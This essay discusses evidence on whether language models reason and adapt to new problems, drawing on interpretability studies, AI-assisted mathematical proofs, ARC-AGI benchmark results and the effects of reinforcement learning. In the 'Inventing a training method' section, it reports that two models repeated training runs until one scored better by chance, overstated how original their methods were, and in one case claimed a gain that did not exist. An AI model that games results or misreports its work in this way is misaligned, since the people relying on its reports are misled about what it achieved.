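Researchers can also look for reasoning in a model's internal activity. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from about 20 million games of the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Players must trap their opponent's discs between two of their own, so the legal moves depend on the colour of the discs already on the board. Othello-GPT learned to produce legal moves almost every time.

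The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity, which it did accurately. A probe may find information that the network doesn't use, so they also altered the activity to change the colour of a disc. Othello-GPT's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that it used something like a board to choose its moves, and so that Sutskever's inference from prediction to a model of the world is sometimes correct. But Othello-GPT learned one fixed set of rules from 20 million games, which is a lot of experience by Chollet's measure.

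In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a short inference in a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activated a group of features, or recurring patterns of activity, that represented Texas. These combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

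Haiku had therefore done the two steps internally, instead of only reciting a sentence about Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut alongside the inference. The experiment rules out the idea that models can only look up whole answers. Still, both facts came from training, and joining two facts about American geography is hardly a new kind of problem. In 2026, Mondorf and colleagues found activity shared between ARC-style puzzles with the same underlying operation, which comes closer to the abstraction that fluid intelligence needs.

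### Facts scattered across the training data

Two results from Owain Evans's research group seem to contradict each other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund, Evans and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

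Web pages usually mention the celebrity first, so the researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. They could easily reverse a fact in the prompt, so they could make the inference but had not learned the reversed fact from training.

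*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi, Evans and colleagues, found that models could infer a fact that no training example stated. The researchers trained a model on the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". Without writing out any reasoning, the model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people there eat. Other models, trained on the results of single coin tosses, could identify that the coin was biased. The models made these inferences unreliably, and did worse when they were smaller or the patterns were complicated.

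The two findings are consistent if models learn mainly what improves their predictions. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps a model predict every distance, but knowing who composed *Abyssal Melodies* doesn't help it predict a sentence that begins with the composer's name. If this is right, Sutskever's argument holds for facts that help predict many training examples, but models may miss even an obvious consequence of a fact when inferring it wouldn't help them predict the training text.

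### New mathematics

Mathematicians can check whether an argument was retrieved more easily than most people can, because a problem that has stayed open for years has no published proof to retrieve. One example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials of degree *d* in yes-or-no variables. It says that if the polynomial's value stays between 0 and 1 and varies by a reasonable amount, at least one variable must have a fair amount of influence, meaning that flipping it tends to change the value. What counts as fair depends on *d*, not on the number of variables. The conjecture implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions can't manage with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer.

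In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson recalls posing the problem with Andris Ambainis in 2009 and blogging ten years later about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. A model that retrieved that attempt would have failed. According to Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found a correct proof in 2026 using a non-public Anthropic model. The company also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

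People can still mistake a solution that a model found in an obscure publication for the model's own work. heise online's *Creative solution* describes an earlier case in which AI seemed to have solved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Thomas Bloom clarified that it had only found solutions already in print. That explanation is very unlikely for a conjecture that the people who proposed it were still trying to prove.

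A new proof may still recombine known methods. Earlier in 2026, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. Nature reported that the strategy surprised specialists. Tao, quoted by heise online, explained that people had habitually started by translating the problem into continuous mathematics. The AI stayed with whole numbers and used existing tools from discrete mathematics. Two AI-assisted teams later obtained results on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid had developed. François Charton, an AI engineer quoted by Physics World, says that language models have proved useful for finding similar problems and proofs in past literature.

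Some mathematicians see new ideas in the work of language models. In August 2026, Claude made an advance on the distribution of prime numbers, and James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". In October, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", in a message quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She also complained that the paper was almost unreadable, and Aaronson noted that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs released that day.

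The same difficulty applies to the most famous result. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians have verified it with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains new ideas.

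Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Making such a connection would be recombination, and mathematicians admire people who manage it, so calling a proof recombination doesn't show that the model lacked fluid intelligence. A stronger objection is that developers have trained these models intensively on mathematics, so finding proofs may be a highly practised skill even when each problem is new. Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some types of mathematics than others, as one would expect if practice mattered a great deal.

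### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested models on a kind of discovery that is harder to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe asking two models to invent a better way to train a language model. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access.

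GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and the model seems to have produced it by copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both described their methods as more original than they were. In mathematics, a proof checker would have rejected such a result at once, whereas a lucky training run looks like progress until somebody repeats it.

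Marcus could fairly cite this as a failure to go beyond known methods. But two newer models that had probably read about the human method also failed to match it, so part of the difficulty was in running experiments rather than coming up with the idea. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test is also demanding, because it compared the models with a single successful paper, which many human researchers given the same 3,000 hours would not have matched either.

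## How models came to solve the ARC-AGI tests, and what each side concluded

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although language models had improved greatly at most other tasks. Chollet saw this as evidence that base models can't solve new problems, however much text they learn from.

Programs built for the test did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the contest record rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. Leading entries used test-time training, in which a program briefly trains a network on a puzzle's examples, usually with rotated and recoloured copies, before answering that puzzle.

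In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. It reached 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing, generating 1,024 answers per puzzle instead of six. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the test's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

OpenAI had trained the preview on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this, because those puzzles exist to teach solvers the format, but Marcus objected that people don't need so much practice. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version that used less computing power and scored 53% at its medium setting. The preview's score therefore overstated what customers could use, though 53% was still about ten times GPT-4o's score.

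### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC Prize released version 2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids, but some puzzles combined several rules and others used shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver had to infer. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for version 1. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people with no special training, and the average person scored 60%. The released version of o3 scored 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

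The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Commercial models were ahead by the end of that year, when ARC Prize (2025) reported a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by adding a loop in which the model proposed a solution, checked it against the examples and revised it. The loop also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. By March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described versions 1 and 2 as effectively saturated.

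In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Contest entries run offline, so they can't use a commercial model. Chen's result shows that a specially built system can master this kind of puzzle, but it is weaker evidence about general-purpose language models. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that solved 13.33% of the public version 2 test without a neural network.

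### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

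The score depends on action efficiency, or how few moves a solver needs compared with people. If people typically complete a level in *h* moves and the model takes *a* moves, then

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes 20 moves where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

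The human figure is the median among players who completed the level, so people who gave up don't lower the standard. Only moves count, so a model can reason between them for any length of time without penalty. In terms of Chollet's formula, the score measures how much experience a solver needs within the game but leaves out everything it learned beforehand.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at the launch in March, with 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation then studied 160 runs by two newer models, which still scored below 1%, and attributed their scores to recurring errors in reasoning. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

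ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the test under one setup and 99.9% under another. With the second setup, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. The organization had expected a gap in efficiency between people and AI to remain even after models learned to finish the games.

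| Version | Date | Solver | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing |
| 1 | April 2025 | Released o3 (medium) | 53% |
| 2 | April 2025 | Released o3 (medium) | 3% |
| 2 | 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| 2 | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
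| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard harness, 99.9% provider adapter |
| 3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard harness, 100% provider adapter |

### What a model remembers between moves

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that feeds a model observations and controls what information it keeps between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes and discards its hidden reasoning after each move. The other harness, called a provider adapter, keeps that reasoning too and condenses the record when it gets too long.

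OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that retaining and condensing the model's reasoning tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. No leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

The Foundation originally refused to use harnesses for its official scores, because they can contain strategies that people worked out. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test that program. The public games are easier than the private ones, and anyone can study them.

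In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the software for Astra's near-perfect result. But the provider adapter gives Astra no information about the games, and similar settings only tripled Sol's score, which was 13.33% even on the easier public games, so the model clearly matters too. The higher score seems the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because people also remember what they were thinking. The lower score measures how well Astra performs when it has to choose what to write down, which is a real limitation for some purposes.

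ARC Prize now reports both scores. It still thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, which also puts every company's model under the same conditions. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led under those conditions in December with 81.2%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, or 97.5% with an adapter. So the ranking of models also depends on the harness.

Astra costs much more per game than a person. ARC Prize paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. This comes to about $18 for a completed game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, roughly 19 times as much. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, but Astra's price covers far more than electricity.

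### Whether working on the problem counts

The Foundation credits reasoning models, but not base models, with some fluid intelligence, because a reasoning model can build a new procedure for the problem it is given. Chollet and colleagues describe a chain of reasoning as a program written in ordinary language, which the model can test and rewrite.

A sceptic could argue that the intelligence lies in the procedure around the network, and that the network itself still only retrieves. This objection is reasonable for Poetiq's loop, which outsiders wrote for these puzzles, but less convincing when a model generates and corrects its own reasoning. People also solve unfamiliar problems by trying ideas and rejecting them, and we credit the person with the intelligence, even if they use a notepad.

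Extended reasoning may matter less than this account suggests. Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". It had still been trained to reason, so it wasn't a base model, and it could presumably work things out in its notes over many moves. But the result suggests that it is hard to tell from the outside whether a model is answering directly or adapting to a problem.

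A model can solve some ARC puzzles without prior training. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers, starts from random values for each puzzle and trains only on that one. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. It had no other puzzles to recall, so its success came from adaptation and the assumptions its designers built in. By Chollet's definition, it has some fluid intelligence, but within a very narrow range of tasks.

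### Generalization or dense coverage

Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being prompted to. This is the Foundation's main evidence that training densely covered the puzzles in versions 1 and 2, leaving few that were really unfamiliar. Chollet and colleagues admit they can't measure how much this familiarity helped.

They also compared two versions of Gemini 3 on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Deep Think solved it after writing 138,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro needed only 96. With so few tokens, Gemini 3 Pro probably didn't search through many ideas. It may have recognized a familiar type of puzzle, or the puzzle may have been easy.

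The Foundation goes further and argues that AI reasoning is still tied to what the base model knows, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. The claim about people is too strong, since they also do much better on Wason's card puzzle when its content is familiar. The claim about AI is more plausible, and would explain why models are so good at mathematics and programming.

Version 3 was a harder test of this idea because the designers deliberately made the private games different from the 25 public ones. They also checked that each game was new by trying to write one program that solved two games. If that program was less than half the combined length of two separate programs, they considered the games too similar.

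Astra's behaviour in these games looks a lot like learning. It invented a shorthand for recording objects, rules and plans. For example, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the player's position, load and direction. In a separate experiment where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them. It also wrote code to compare its predictions with what happened.

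OpenAI had about five months between the launch of version 3 and Astra's results, long enough to train a model on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize reports no sign of such training comparable to Gemini's colour codes, but outsiders can't rule it out. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the Foundation expects reasoning models to do well under those conditions.

Astra's results therefore fit the claim that reasoning depends on knowledge, but only if "knowledge" includes general experience with puzzles and games, which most people also have. If the claim means that a model must have practised something very close to each new game, the results are strong evidence against it. The simplest explanation is that Astra has considerable fluid intelligence within small, rule-governed worlds, though the games don't show how far this extends.

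### What reinforcement learning adds

Reasoning models might owe their success to new abilities that they gained during reinforcement learning, or this training might only draw out abilities that the base model already had. Researchers investigate this by giving both models many attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

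$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable without letting it solve anything new. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt. It will solve about two of them with one attempt per problem, and about 99 with 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, the new model will solve far more problems than the base model with one attempt, but fewer with 256.

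In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when both had enough attempts. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce.

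Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning for some of the hardest problems, and they usually found at least one valid solution. Programming problems, where guessing rarely works, showed the same pattern.

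*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Liu's team trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles. On some tasks the original model failed every attempt, while the trained one often succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the trained model did little or no better than the original when both were allowed many attempts. But the original model had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, so this wasn't a clean comparison with a base model.

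Later experiments used artificial tasks to control what a model already knew. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then helped it combine them in longer sequences that it had not practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) found real gains from reinforcement learning when the problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when they were easy or much too hard.

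These results are compatible, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, but the model needs some relevant skills to start with, and many training runs mainly improve reliability. If Yue and colleagues are right, the Foundation goes too far in saying that base models can only memorize and interpolate, because base models sometimes produce the same reasoning as the models trained from them. Proponents of scaling also can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep adding abilities in fields the base model knows little about.

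### How Chollet and Marcus revised their views

In 2024, Chollet thought progress towards AGI had stalled. o3's result changed his mind about the best models. He called it a surprising and important advance, and said no earlier GPT model had adapted to new tasks in this way. He didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he correctly predicted that it would struggle with version 2 of the test.

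At the end of 2025, ARC Prize expected version 3 to require new ideas. After Astra solved it, ARC Prize described the model as "meaningful progress towards generalization", in an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication. ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, and had said at version 3's launch that solving the test wouldn't prove AGI. Outsiders don't know enough about Astra's training to judge whether it relied on new ideas or on more of the old ones.

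In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of Astra's results, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and a likely advance. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate, and he saw Astra's shorthand as "extraordinarily vindicating". He also called his reaction very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability would be outside the test.

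Astra is evidence for Marcus's view that symbols help with reasoning about unfamiliar situations. It is weaker evidence that neural networks need a separate symbolic component, since a network may have learned to write the shorthand itself. Marcus acknowledged that outsiders know little about how Astra works. He now expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world, a narrower objection than his earlier one about generalizing beyond the training data.

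### A test of invention

ARC Prize plans to release version 4 in the first quarter of 2027. The organizers accept that models can now work through open problems in mathematics once people have stated them formally. Faisal reports that the new version will test whether AI can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.

The Foundation has always intended to replace each test once AI could pass it, though critics sometimes accuse it of moving the goalposts. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Version 4 may not fit this standard as well, because invention is often hard for people too. If most people can't do the new tasks, a model's failure won't show that it lacks an ability most people have.
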